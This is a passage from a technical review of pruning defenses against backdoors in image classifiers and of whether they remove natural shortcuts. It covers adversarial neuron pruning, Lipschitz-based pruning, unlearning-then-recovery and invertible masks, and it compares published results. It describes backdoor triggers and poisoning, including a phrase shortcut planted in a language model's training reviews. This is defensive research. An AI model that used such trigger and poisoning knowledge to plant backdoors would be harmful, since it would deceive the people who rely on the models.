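L is the loss on the clean pictures, and ⊙ means that each unit's weights are multiplied by that unit's own number. The first term keeps the masked network accurate, and the second keeps it accurate even under the most harmful changes to the weights. Those changes can raise a trigger unit's weights to 1.4 times their normal size when m = 1, but only to 0.4 times when m = 0. Lowering the mask therefore makes the unit harder to activate, and it reduces clean accuracy only slightly because the unit was inactive on clean pictures. The algorithm alternates between making the changes more harmful and improving the masks. After 2,000 rounds, the defender prunes every unit whose mask is below 0.2.

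In Wu and Wang's 2021 tests on CIFAR-10 with 500 clean pictures, their method left much less of the backdoor than Fine-Pruning did. For BadNets, which pastes a small patch onto the picture, the remaining attack success rate was 0.45%, against 5.34% after Fine-Pruning. For Blend, which mixes a faint second image into the whole picture, it was 0.46% against 65.39%. For an attack that generates a different patch for every picture, it was 0.88% against 20.73%. The better criterion may not be the only reason, since Wu and Wang prune units in every layer and Fine-Pruning prunes them in only one. Clean accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points for BadNets, more than twice the drop with Fine-Pruning, but by only 1.4 points for Blend, compared with 2.4 for Fine-Pruning.

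The criterion assumes that the units most easily made to cause errors on clean pictures are the trigger's units. This is only roughly true, because networks without a backdoor also contain sensitive units, and a more thorough search finds more of them. When Wu and Wang used ten steps instead of one to find the most harmful changes at ε = 0.4, the number of pruned units in the Blend test rose from 233 to 296, but the attack success rate after pruning also rose, from 0.46% to 31.34%. So many units looked sensitive that the masks no longer picked out the right ones.

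### Unusually large weights

The defenses described so far need clean pictures, but the method in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) uses only the network's weights. A trigger is often a small change to the picture that causes a large change in some units. The Lipschitz constant of a function measures this sensitivity as the largest possible ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that produced it. Zheng and colleagues treat each channel as a function of the picture and expect channels that respond to the trigger to have high constants.

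The exact constant is hard to compute, but the weights give an upper limit for it. For channel k in layer l, in a network that uses the ReLU,

Lip(k, l) ≤ σ(W_k) · σ(W¹) · σ(W²) · … · σ(Wˡ⁻¹)

W_k holds the channel's own weights, W¹ to Wˡ⁻¹ are the weights of the earlier layers, and σ(W) is the greatest factor by which W can stretch its input. All channels in a layer share the factors from earlier layers, so comparing them only requires σ(W_k). The defender prunes a channel if

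σ(W_k) > μ + u·s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of these values in the layer, and u is a number the defender chooses. With μ = 1.0, s = 0.2 and u = 3, the limit is 1.6. The rule can work only in layers with enough channels. Among K values, none can lie more than √(K − 1) standard deviations above the mean, so with u = 3 a layer needs at least 11 channels before the defender can prune anything. In the five-unit layer above, the rule would leave the backdoor in place whatever the weights were.

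In the 2022 tests, average attack success over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.7% to 2.8%, clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points, and the procedure took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor. However, the defender has to choose u without being able to measure attack success. Values of 3 to 4 worked for most of the networks tested, but the best value for VGG-16, a common architecture, was about 9, which would not have worked on the others.

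The method assumes that a few trigger channels stand out from the rest of their layer. Zheng and colleagues support this with plots from a network attacked with BadNets, where channels that reacted strongly to the trigger also tended to have a high limit. In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, a survey of defenses, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) conclude from the same plots that most channels reacted to the trigger at least a little and didn't fall into two separate groups. Any cut-off will therefore miss some channels that help the trigger or remove some that don't.

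Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, tested the connection between weights and function more directly. They pruned one channel at a time and measured how much the loss rose on clean pictures and on triggered ones. Channels that mattered to the trigger mostly had larger weights than other channels of equal importance to the clean task, presumably because they needed extra weights to detect the trigger. However, some channels mattered to both tasks, and some of the more advanced attacks used trigger channels whose small weights made them look idle. Li, Jiang and Yi therefore combine a penalty on large weights with a step that weakens performance on the clean task to expose hidden trigger channels, and another that protects the channels most important to that task.

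### Unlearning the task and recovering it

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, also weaken the clean task, and they make this the center of their method. They start by training the network in reverse on a few clean pictures, changing all its weights θ to make the loss as high as possible:

max over θ of L(θ)

The defender stops damaging the network when its accuracy has dropped to the level of guessing, which is 10% for ten classes. The pictures used for this contain no trigger, so the process should mainly damage what the network uses for clean pictures and leave the trigger's units intact. The damaged network, θ̂, tends to give every picture the attacker's label, so the defender also learns what that label is.

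Next they freeze the damaged weights and look for a mask, with one value between 0 and 1 for each unit, that lowers the loss on the same pictures again:

min over m of L(m⊙θ̂)

The defender suspects the units that end up with low mask values and prunes them from the original, undamaged network.

The method depends on unlearning being able to change individual weights while recovery can only turn down whole units. If recovery could also adjust individual weights, it would reverse the damage and reveal nothing about the trigger. Li and colleagues think that limiting recovery to whole units forces the network to reuse the trigger's units to replace lost clean features, which lowers those units' mask values. A simpler explanation may be that, if the damaged network gives every input the attacker's label, turning down the units that favor this label is one of the few ways a mask can improve accuracy.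 Either way, the method needs unlearning to push the network toward the attacker's label, and Dunnett and colleagues object that there is little evidence of this beyond a few images of internal activations.

Experiments by Li and colleagues show that unlearning and recovery are both necessary. Attack success didn't fall when they skipped unlearning, and clean accuracy dropped sharply when they skipped recovery. Running recovery at the same level of detail as unlearning hardly affected the trigger. With 500 clean images, the full method cut average attack success across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 from 96.3% to 5.0% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points. Adversarial Neuron Pruning left average attack success at 14.3% in the same tests. Against BadNets, the full method needed to remove only 41 units, while Adversarial Neuron Pruning removed 94.

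When Li and colleagues used 5,000 clean pictures instead of 500, clean accuracy fell from nearly 90% to below 30% for two attacks whose triggers cover the whole picture. They suspect that such triggers are easily confused with clean features, so more unlearning makes the method prune clean units. They also report that the method works less well when the attacker poisons 1% of the data or less, because the trigger's features are then easier to hide among clean ones. Both problems could affect natural shortcuts, since a background fills much of the picture and a copyright tag can be rare.

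### Measuring the response to the trigger itself

All of these criteria are substitutes for a measurement that the defender can't make. Anyone who has the trigger can add it to a picture and see which units react. Zheng and colleagues defined trigger-activated change for this purpose:

TAC_k = (1/n) · Σ ‖a_k(xᵢ) − a_k(T(xᵢ))‖

T(xᵢ) is picture xᵢ with the trigger added. A channel produces a grid of numbers for each picture, and the double bars stand for the overall size of the difference between two grids. If a unit has a single output, as in the toy layer, this is the absolute difference.

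On the toy layer's cars, TAC is 3.0 for B, 1.2 for D and 0 for the other three units. A defender who prunes by TAC removes B first, which repairs the classifier without touching A. But if the defender also removes D, the clean horse's total drops to −0.8 and the classifier labels it a car. Pruning by dormancy would remove D near the end because clean pictures activate it, while TAC ranks it second because the trigger affects it. TAC doesn't measure what else a unit does, so even a perfect measurement of the response to the trigger doesn't show which units are safe to remove.

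Researchers use TAC to evaluate other criteria and to study attacks whose triggers they know. Xu and Koffas (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, computed it for 512 units in networks with different backdoors and found units with much higher values than any in a clean network. They conclude that triggers designed to be invisible in the image, or to blend in with the network's normal features, can still leave conspicuous traces in individual units.

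Someone who suspects that a copyright tag is acting as a shortcut can paste it onto pictures and compute the same quantity directly, instead of guessing from dormancy or the size of the weights. This measurement also misses units like D.

In 2025, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, found a way to estimate TAC without the trigger. They work with the activations h(x) in the layer just before the final scores. For each class k, they look for the smallest shift s_k that makes the network assign every clean picture to that class when added to these activations:

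min ½‖s_k‖² subject to (w_k − w_j)·(h(xᵢ) + s_k) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every picture xᵢ

The vector w_k contains the final layer's weights for class k. The condition requires class k to score at least as high as every other class on each picture. The problem is convex, so standard software can reliably find the best solution.

The idea is that training on poisoned data makes the attacker's class unusually easy to reach, and that the trigger causes close to the smallest shift needed to reach it. The attacker's class should then need a smaller shift than any other class, and that shift should resemble the trigger's real effect on each unit. On a CIFAR-10 network attacked with BadNets, the shift for the attacker's class was 2.35 standard deviations below the average over the ten classes, and the next smallest was only 0.44 below. The estimated shift also correlated strongly with the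 true TAC. But clean networks also have classes that are easy to reach. The smallest shift was 1.48 standard deviations below average in a clean CIFAR-10 network and 2.45 below in a clean network with 200 classes. Iwahana and colleagues therefore used a stricter cut-off for the dataset with 200 classes, 3.5 standard deviations below average instead of 2.0.

They tried pruning with the estimate, but it worked less well than fine-tuning the network to give the correct label even with the shift added, so they mainly used the estimate for fine-tuning. This lowered average attack success over six attacks on CIFAR-10 from 99.7% to 2.4%, and clean accuracy by 1.5 points. The estimate identified trigger units more accurately than earlier methods did, but it was still more useful for retraining those units than for removing them. One would expect this if many of the units resemble D more than B.

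### Masks that allow for shared units

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, build the possibility of shared units into the method. They learn two masks together, one meant to remove the backdoor and keep the task, the other meant to do the opposite. Each unit has two learned values between 0 and 1: a determines which side it belongs to, and s determines how far both sides share it. The masks are

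mask = g(a) + s·g(1 − a)

inverse mask = g(1 − a) + s·g(a)

where g is a steep curve that turns values below 0.5 into almost 0 and values above 0.5 into almost 1. There are three main cases:

| a | s | Mask | Inverse mask | Role of the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | Near 0 | Keeps it | Removes it | Clean task |
| Near 0 | Near 0 | Removes it | Keeps it | Backdoor |
| Near 0 or 1 | Near 1 | Keeps it | Keeps it | Shared |

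The algorithm first finds mask values that let the network classify clean pictures correctly under the mask but not under the inverse mask. Since the defender has no trigger, the algorithm then generates one for each picture by searching for a change that alters the full network's prediction and produces the same new prediction under the inverse mask. The inverse mask has removed the units that only the clean task needs, so the change has to work through shared units or backdoor units. The algorithm then adjusts both masks so that the generated trigger no longer changes the network's prediction under the ordinary mask, and repeats the last two steps.

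This approach assumes less about the network than the older criteria do. It can work even if most units serve both the normal task and the backdoor, as long as the trigger depends on some units that the normal task doesn't need. It also assumes that the invented triggers act through the same units as the real one. This seems to be true fairly often, since the more of the altered pictures received the attacker's label, the lower the attack success was after pruning.

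Dunnett and colleagues compared the new method with earlier ones in 288 combinations of attack, network, dataset and poisoning rate. With only two clean pictures per class, the median remaining attack success was 5.6%, against 29.5% for Fine-Pruning, 51.4% for Adversarial Neuron Pruning and 71.1% for Reconstructive Neuron Pruning. With 100 pictures per class, the medians were 4.2%, 12.4%, 16.7% and 80.6%, in the same order. But the new method reduced clean accuracy much more, by a median of 17.3% with two pictures per class and 6.5% with 100, against at most 3.2% and 0.4% for the three older methods. With 100 pictures per class, the best fine-tuning defense did better on both measures, leaving 3.3% attack success with a median accuracy loss of zero.

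The new masks had a clearer advantage in restoring correct labels when clean pictures were scarce. With two clean pictures per class, their median score was 38.9 on a measure of how far triggered pictures remain from full recovery (zero is ideal), compared with 55.3 for the best fine-tuning defense and 65.8 for the best older pruning method. On vision transformers, a newer type of image network, the method worked against two of three attacks. Under the third attack, the network still gave about two thirds of triggered pictures the attacker's label.

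### One attack, very different results

Xu and Koffas ran four of these defenses on the same backdoored networks, all ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned. The table shows the attack success rate, in percent, after each defense for five attacks that use false labels. Before any defense, each attack succeeded at least 97% of the time.

| Attack | Trigger | Fine-Pruning | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Channel Lipschitzness | Reconstructive Neuron Pruning |
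|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | 71.7 | 1.1 | 49.0 | 13.8 |
| Blend | Faint second image | 100.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 58.0 |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 4.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| IAD | Different pattern for each picture | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Bpp | Subtle change of colors | 18.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 5.8 |

Fine-Pruning had 5% of the training data, Adversarial Neuron Pruning and Reconstructive Neuron Pruning each had 1%, and the Lipschitz method had none. Fine-Pruning did worst overall despite having the most data. Only Adversarial Neuron Pruning reduced the success rate of every attack in the table to 3% or less. These differences don't simply reflect how aggressively each method pruned, because Reconstructive Neuron Pruning lost 9 points of clean accuracy on the BadNets network and still left more of the backdoor than Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which lost 1.5 points.

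The two crudest triggers, a patch and a second image, were the hardest to remove. Xu and Koffas suggest that an invisible trigger changes the picture so little that the network must develop especially influential features to detect it, and these features then stand out. If they are right, how a shortcut looks to people is a poor guide to how easy it is to prune, and a conspicuous copyright tag could be harder to remove than a slight color cast.

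Other researchers got different results from the same defenses. After Fine-Pruning was applied to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the BadNets attack still succeeded 3.0% of the time in tests by Zheng and colleagues, 5.3% in those by Wu and Wang, 15.1% in those by Li, Lyu and colleagues, 71.7% in those by Xu and Koffas, and 100% in those by Iwahana and colleagues. For the Blend attack, two studies disagreed about which method worked better. Xu and Koffas measured 100% attack success after Fine-Pruning and 0.3% after Adversarial Neuron Pruning, whereas Iwahana and colleagues measured 14.0% and 91.1%. The Lipschitz method failed in one of Iwahana and colleagues' tests, leaving a network with 10% clean accuracy that gave the attacker's label to every triggered picture.

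The studies differ in how much data the attacker poisoned, how many clean pictures the defender had and how researchers tuned each defense. These details evidently matter as much as the choice of criterion. Tuning may also favor a researcher's own method. Adversarial Neuron Pruning, the Lipschitz method and Reconstructive Neuron Pruning each had its best result against BadNets in the paper that introduced it.

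The 2024 survey by Dunnett and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by testing sixteen defenses under common conditions, in 122,236 experiments. Most of the newer defenses did not clearly improve on two early ones in average performance or consistency across settings. A criterion's published success rate is therefore weak evidence that it will find the units tied to a natural shortcut in another network. A backdoor defender has little other evidence, but someone who can insert the suspected feature can check each candidate unit by measuring its response to that feature.

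## Do natural shortcuts leave the marks these criteria look for?

If premise 3 is right, the units behind a natural shortcut should stand out in the same ways as a trigger's units. Dormancy is the easiest criterion to check, because Linhardt and colleagues built a pruning method on almost the same idea and tested it on features such as watermarks. Others have pruned shortcuts using a network's errors, the way its images cluster, or descriptions of what each unit responds to.

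### Turning down quiet units

Linhardt and colleagues call their method exposure minimization. The user has a trained network and some correctly classified pictures without the shortcut. A weight that matters on these pictures should stay close to its old value, and a weight that they hardly use should shrink. For a weight w on the output of a unit with activation a, a simplified version of the objective is

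min over w of E[a²]·(w − w_old)² + λ·w²

E[a²] is the unit's average squared activation on the user's pictures, and λ sets the strength of the pruning. The first term grows as the signal that the weight passes on moves away from the original signal. The second term penalizes the weight whether or not the unit is active. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = c·w_old, where c = E[a²] / (E[a²] + λ)

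All of a unit's outgoing weights shrink by the same factor c, so the user can multiply the unit's activation by c instead. A unit loses almost all its output if its average squared activation is far below λ, and keeps almost all of it if that average is far above λ. This is a soft form of pruning dormant units, which *Fine-Pruning* removes entirely.

Just retraining the network on the same pictures would be less effective. In ordinary training, the change to a weight is proportional to the activation passing through it, so the outgoing weights of a silent unit hardly change. The penalty on w² shrinks those weights even when the unit is silent.

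For the main tests, Linhardt and colleagues used 700 shortcut-free pictures per class, repeating some pictures in classes that had too few. They then ran an insertion test, adding the shortcut to every test picture.

| Task | Shortcut | Share of the affected class with the shortcut in training | Result of exposure minimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Three pixels in the corner of the 8s | 70% | Adding the shortcut made almost no difference any more |
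| Skin lesions (ISIC) | Colored patches on pictures of moles | 1.5% | The shortcut did less harm, but still some |
| Cartons against crates, envelopes or packets (ImageNet) | Watermark and web address | 43.8% | The best results mostly came from a variant that prunes combinations of units |
| Mountain bikes against tandems (ImageNet) | Gray frame | 2.8% | No gain in accuracy on pictures with the frame |

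The digit classifier originally lost about 30% of its accuracy when every picture carried the mark. Linhardt and colleagues suspect that this small network had learned only a few high-level features and kept the mark nearly separate from the rest. A pruning defense depends on this separation, but the researchers had also added the mark themselves.

The skin patches are a real accident of data collection, and no method completely removed the network's response to them, though exposure minimization and its variant did best. Retraining the whole network left accuracy on pictures with patches almost unchanged, as one would expect if the patch units were inactive during retraining.

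On the mountain-bike task, none of the methods beat the original network when every picture had a frame. The frame had only a small effect on the original network, so the accuracy lost through pruning probably outweighed the gain. Pruning a shortcut that the network barely uses can make the network worse.

The location of the shortcut within the network also varied. Linhardt and colleagues measured how clearly each layer separated pictures with the shortcut from the same pictures without it. The separation was clearest just before the last layer for the digits, but in early layers for the skin patches and the gray frame. *Fine-Pruning* prunes only the last convolutional layer, so it could miss these early-layer shortcuts even if their units were dormant.

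### When the shortcut is in the user's pictures

The results above come from pictures without the shortcut. The next table lists invented activations for five units and how much of its output each unit would keep with λ = 1.

| Unit | Activation on the user's pictures | E[a²] | Share of output kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, absent from the pictures | Almost none | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Shortcut, in a tenth of the pictures | 3 when present | 0.9 | 0.47 |
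| Shortcut, in a quarter of the pictures | 3 when present | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| Core feature, in half the pictures | 2 when present | 2 | 0.67 |
| Rare but valid feature, in 1 of 500 pictures | 3 when present | 0.018 | 0.02 |

If the shortcut is absent from the sample, its unit loses 99% of its output. If the shortcut appears in a quarter of the pictures, its unit keeps 69%, slightly more than the core unit, so pruning weakens the core feature more than the shortcut. The copyright tag appears on about a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC. In a sample that is half horses, it would appear on about a tenth of the pictures, and its unit would keep nearly half its output.

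*Fine-Pruning* would rank two of these units differently because it uses the plain average of the activation. That average is 0.75 for the shortcut that appears in a quarter of the pictures and 1.0 for the core feature, so *Fine-Pruning* would prune the shortcut unit first. But if the defender's pictures contain the shortcut in its usual place, the shortcut helps the network classify them, and *Fine-Pruning*'s stopping rule may keep its unit from being pruned.

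A unit tied to a shortcut can stay active on pictures that don't contain the shortcut. On the task of telling cartons from packets, Linhardt and colleagues found that accuracy on watermarked pictures sometimes fell as they used more pictures for milder pruning. They suspect that some of the additional pictures contained features similar to the watermark, which activated the same units and so protected them from pruning. Lettering on a packet might have this effect.

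The dormancy criterion therefore also works for natural shortcuts when the user's pictures rarely activate the shortcut's units. The units often don't have to be completely inactive. If a feature appeared in 1.5% of the pictures, with the same activation of 3, its unit would keep 12% of its output. Someone who knows the shortcut can also make these activations rare by removing the pictures that contain it, as Linhardt and colleagues did by hand for the skin patches and the watermarks. This is much harder for a background that appears in nearly every picture of a class, and in that case pruning by dormancy would keep the shortcut's units.

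### Rare features that the task needs

In the last row of the table, a valid feature that appears in 1 of 500 pictures keeps 2% of its output, much like a shortcut that is absent from the pictures. Relying on dormancy can therefore suppress rare but valid features, because the formula depends only on how strongly the available pictures activate a feature's unit, not on whether the feature is valid.

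When Linhardt and colleagues reduced the number of pictures from 700 per class to as few as 25, the network usually still became much less sensitive to the shortcut, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures tended to fall. A small sample doesn't cover all the features the network needs, and the method prunes some of those missing from the sample.

The loss may fall on particular groups. Linhardt and colleagues also trained a network to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity portraits. The network treated shirt collars as evidence against blond hair. The researchers pruned it with the variant that works on combinations of units, using 200 pictures per class that the network had classified mainly by the hair. Pruning reduced the network's reliance on collars, and it then recognized more of the blond men and more of the blond people with neckties or goatees. Covering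 the lower part of the pictures had a similar effect, which supports the view that collars were the problem.

But the pruned network found fewer of the blond people who wore hats or appeared in blurry pictures. Linhardt and colleagues think the original network had used weaker clues there, such as lipstick or heavy makeup, because the hair was hard to see. Such pictures are rare, so the small sample probably contained few of them, and the method pruned the clues. Makeup is itself a spurious feature, so this example doesn't clearly show the loss of a valid one. It shows that a nearly unchanged overall result can hide a loss for a small group.

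Backdoor defenders face the same risk because they also judge a unit by a few hundred ordinary pictures. They usually report only average clean accuracy, and pruning a feature that matters in 1 of 500 pictures can lower that average by at most 0.2 percentage points.

### Shortcuts that spread over many units

A silent unit is useful evidence only if the units that encode the shortcut encode little else. Linhardt and colleagues tested this by adding four shortcuts to the digit 8, one at a time: the corner mark, a blur, a color shift and the removal of the digit's lower part. Pruning single units worked for the corner mark but lowered accuracy for the other three.

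To find out why, they measured how concentrated the shortcut's effect was. They compared each layer's activations with and without the shortcut and computed

√(sum of squared changes) / (sum of absolute changes)

The ratio is 1 if only one unit changes and gets smaller as the change spreads across more units. In the five-unit layer from the horse-and-car example, the red square changes unit B by 3.0 and unit D by 1.2, so the ratio is √(9 + 1.44) / 4.2 = 0.77. If all five units shared the total change equally, the ratio would be 0.45. In the digit network, the corner mark had the most concentrated effect of the four shortcuts, which may explain why it was the only one per-unit pruning could remove.

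This is direct evidence that shortcuts differ in the property pruning depends on, though it comes from one small network. It also fits the earlier comparison between copyright tags and backgrounds.

A shortcut can also be hard to assign to any unit. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, point out that a network may rely on the size of an object, the color profile of a picture or the absence of a feature. They make this point about methods that highlight the important parts of a picture, but shortcuts based on absence are also a problem for the dormancy criterion. If a network treats a missing patch as a sign of cancer, the unit that detects the patch is inactive in exactly the pictures where the shortcut misleads the network.

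Even a fixed phrase may depend on something the network already uses. Linhardt and colleagues added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive movie reviews used to train a language model. The model came to rely on the sentence so heavily that its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, when every test review ended with it. The shortcut didn't develop when the researchers left out the word "unrefined". The model splits that word into pieces, including "fine", which it already treated as a sign of a positive review. The shortcut seems to have grown out of a core feature, which would make it less likely to have its own units.

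### Units that are active when the network is wrong

*NeuronTune* needs pictures in which the shortcut is present and misleading. It works on the last layer before the class scores. For each unit i and class y, it computes

δ = median activation on misclassified pictures of class y − median activation on correctly classified pictures of class y

If δ is above zero for any class, the method sets the unit's output to zero. It then retrains the final layer on equal numbers of pictures from each class and repeats both steps.

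The invented results for the horse-and-car classifier show how this differs from dormancy. Suppose one unit has activation 3 when a copyright tag is present and 0 otherwise. Four of the five misclassified cars carry a tag, so their median activation is 3. Only one of the 45 correctly classified cars does, so their median is 0. For cars, δ is therefore 3, and the method removes the unit. For horses, δ is −3, because the one misclassified horse has no tag and most of the others do, so the tag would seem essential from the horse results alone. Exposure minimization with λ = 1 would keep 82% of the unit's output, because half of the 100 photographs carry a tag.

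On Waterbirds, retraining alone gave a worst-group accuracy of 82.7%, and suppressing the suspect units as well raised it to 92.2%. On CelebA, where gender is the shortcut for blond hair, suppression raised it from 53.9% to 83.1%. The gain was 8.7 percentage points on a sentence comparison task and less than 1 point on a toxic comment recognition task. Waterbirds is a favorable case because each class in its validation set has equal numbers of land and water backgrounds, so many pictures contradict the shortcut. The CelebA result is more impressive because only 182 of nearly 20,000 validation pictures show blond men, who contradict the shortcut there.

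These gains show that removing chosen units can help with natural shortcuts, even backgrounds and gender, but not that those units contained only the shortcut. *NeuronTune* describes most units as mixtures of core and spurious features. For landbirds, the units with the highest scores responded mainly to water, but those with the lowest scores responded to both birds and land backgrounds. Some units that look useful therefore also encode part of the background feature.

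The criterion could also flag core units. A car that the network mistakes for a horse may look somewhat like one, so the unit for legs is more active on misclassified cars than on correctly classified ones. This example suggests that a misleading unit for one class can be a core unit for another, contrary to the argument that *NeuronTune* relies on.

Partial suppression didn't work. On CelebA, multiplying the suspect activations by values from 0.2 to 0.8 gave worst-group accuracies of 71.5% to 73.1%, about the same as the 73.0% with no suppression. Setting them to zero gave 87.3%. The final layer can undo a factor of 0.2 by multiplying the corresponding weight by five, but it can't recover an activation that has been set to zero. The same problem could affect exposure minimization if the user retrained the network afterwards.

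In the simplified linear model that *NeuronTune* analyzes, removing the suspect units and retraining brings the weight on the core feature closer to its correct value but leaves the total weight on the shortcut unchanged. A better worst-group score may therefore come from stronger use of the core feature while the model still relies on the shortcut.

### Removing connections instead of units

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, remove individual weights and leave the units in place. Their method, PruSC, builds on the observation that pictures with the same shortcut end up close together in the network's last hidden layer. When they sorted CelebA pictures into eight clusters by their activations, on average 97.3% of the pictures in a cluster shared the same gender and 97.0% shared the same hair color, although the network had been trained only on hair color.

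Such clusters are weaker evidence for pruning than they may seem, because they reflect distances across all units in a layer. A small shift in every unit can separate two groups as well as a large shift in one unit.

PruSC freezes the network's weights and learns which to keep. It favors connections that bring pictures of the same class but different clusters closer together and push pictures from the same cluster apart. It removes about half of all weights, then fine-tunes the rest on a selected tenth or so of the training data, with equal numbers from each class and extra attention to pictures that don't fit their cluster. Worst-group accuracy rose from 49.7% to 89.7% on CelebA, from 74.9% to 82.5% on Waterbirds, and from 34.4% to 75.1% on a version of the skin data in which nearly half the benign cases and none of the malignant ones had patches.

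Le and colleagues then tested the steps separately on CelebA, using a smaller network.

| Treatment | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 48.5% |
| PruSC's pruning alone | 43.7% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 78.9% |
| Ordinary pruning, then fine-tuning | 41.8% |
| PruSC's pruning, then fine-tuning | 89.6% |

Pruning alone did not help. Fine-tuning without pruning produced most of the improvement, and pruning the right connections first added almost 11 points. The choice of connections matters, since ordinary pruning canceled the benefit of fine-tuning.

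If the shortcut had occupied a few separate connections, removing half the weights with a method designed to find them should have immediately improved accuracy on the worst group. More likely, the shortcut and the core feature shared many connections, and the remaining weights had to be adjusted before the model could rely on the core feature. The 50% figure is weak evidence of how far the shortcut had spread, because Le and colleagues chose it and many of the removed weights may have been doing nothing.

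### Pruning units by description

Another approach is to describe what each unit responds to and remove the units with irrelevant descriptions. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) did this automatically in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*. They collected the pictures that activated each unit most, had one model caption them and another summarize the captions, and tested the candidate descriptions on newly generated pictures.

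They applied this to a network that sorts EuroSAT satellite images into ten types of land cover. In one of its intermediate layers, 41.65% of the units had descriptions related to fishing. Removing them all left accuracy at 95.26%, with no change in any class. Another 29.74% had descriptions related to pink or purple. Removing those lowered overall accuracy to 24.33%, and accuracy in six of the ten classes fell to zero.

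The fishing result shows why an odd description is poor evidence of a shortcut. Bai and colleagues looked for strongly activating pictures in general photo collections as well as in EuroSAT. The fishing units may have responded to ordinary photographs of fishing and stayed inactive on satellite pictures. If so, they resemble the idle units that *Fine-Pruning* removes before it reaches the units that respond to the trigger.

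Bai and colleagues interpret the pink and purple units as spurious because these colors seem unrelated to land cover. But the drop in accuracy shows only that the network needed those units. Color can be a useful clue to vegetation or water, and removing almost a third of a layer might damage the network whatever the units detected. Testing the network on pictures where the colors no longer predict the land cover could show whether they are a shortcut or a core feature. If they were a shortcut, it was spread over hundreds of units that the classifier needed.

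Networks without a known backdoor can have many spare units. In a second land-cover network, Bai and colleagues removed over half the units in each of two layers because their descriptions matched no other unit's. After they retrained the final classifier, accuracy was 72.0% and 71.8% for the two layers, compared with 71.6% before. Removing the same number of units at random gave 70.0% and 71.0%. Finding units that a network doesn't need to classify a set of clean pictures is therefore weak evidence that those units serve a shortcut.

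### What theory suggests about the other criteria

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) ask when a network would store a shortcut separately. They study a network with one hidden layer whose inputs are long lists of 1s and −1s. The correct label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, so the network has to combine them. The third number is an easy shortcut because it usually matches the label.

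If exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, the network provably classifies almost every ordinary example correctly and almost every exception wrongly. This happens even when the data would be enough to learn the real rule if there were no shortcut. Pruning can't repair such a network, because the core feature is too weak to replace the shortcut.

LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when exceptions to the shortcut make up a fixed share of the data, the network eventually learns the real rule as well and divides into separate groups of units for the rule and the shortcut. This is the best theoretical support for premise 3, since pruning could remove one group and leave the other. But the model has only one hidden layer and one very simple shortcut, and the experiments with larger networks point toward more sharing of units between the rule and the shortcut.

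The theory also casts doubt on pruning units with unusually large weights. In the model, the shortcut's part of the weights grows exponentially early in training and comes to dominate. If this happens in most units of a layer, none stands out from the average, and Zheng and colleagues' cut-off would remove nothing. The criterion would work better on a rare shortcut that affects only a few units.

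Adversarial Neuron Pruning should depend on the user's pictures much as dormancy does. Changing the weights could activate a silent tag unit and make the network label cars as horses, which would expose the unit. But if the pictures include tagged horses, the accuracy term in the method's objective favors keeping the unit. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning relies on a damaged network favoring one label. A tag might bias the network toward "horse" in this way, but in Waterbirds each class has its own background, so the shortcut doesn't favor a single label.

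The experiments on natural shortcuts described here don't test these predictions. Linhardt and colleagues compare exposure minimization with retraining and related methods, while Le and colleagues and *NeuronTune* compare against methods designed for spurious correlations. None of the three includes a backdoor pruning defense. Tao and colleagues test *Fine-Pruning* on ordinary classifiers, but they don't measure the effect of a known shortcut.

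A direct test could use the skin data in which nearly half the benign cases have patches. A researcher would run Adversarial Neuron Pruning twice on the same network, once using clean pictures with patches among them and once using only clean pictures without patches, then test both pruned networks on malignant cases with added patches. If the reasoning about dormancy is right, the defense should work noticeably better when its clean pictures have no patches.

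## When the trigger and the task share units

Most pruning methods switch off whole units, so they can separate a shortcut from the task only if the two use different units. The results for PruSC, and for three of the four shortcuts added to the digit 8, suggest that the shortcut and the task often share units. When they do, the harm from pruning depends on how the features share those units.

### What sharing means

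Adding a feature to a picture changes the activations of a layer's n units. Let c be the n-dimensional vector of average changes for the core feature, and s the same vector for the shortcut or trigger. The two features are entangled in the layer if at least one unit k has both cₖ ≠ 0 and sₖ ≠ 0. In a real network almost every unit changes a little, so applying this definition requires a cut-off above zero.

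Two entangled features can still have quite different directions. This depends on the sum

c·s = c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + cₙsₙ

If it is zero, the directions are at right angles. There are three cases:

- **One shared unit.** A single unit responds to both features, which may also have units of their own. Unit D in the horse-and-car layer, which responds to legs and somewhat to the red square, is an example.
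- **Separate directions over the same units.** Several units respond to both features, but c·s = 0.
- **Overlapping directions.** Several units respond to both features, and c·s is not zero.

If the features share only one unit, their directions always overlap a little, because that unit contributes the only nonzero term to their dot product. This overlap may be harmless, as in the horse-and-car layer, where removing B repaired the classifier and D could stay. Pruning is harder when the features share all their units.

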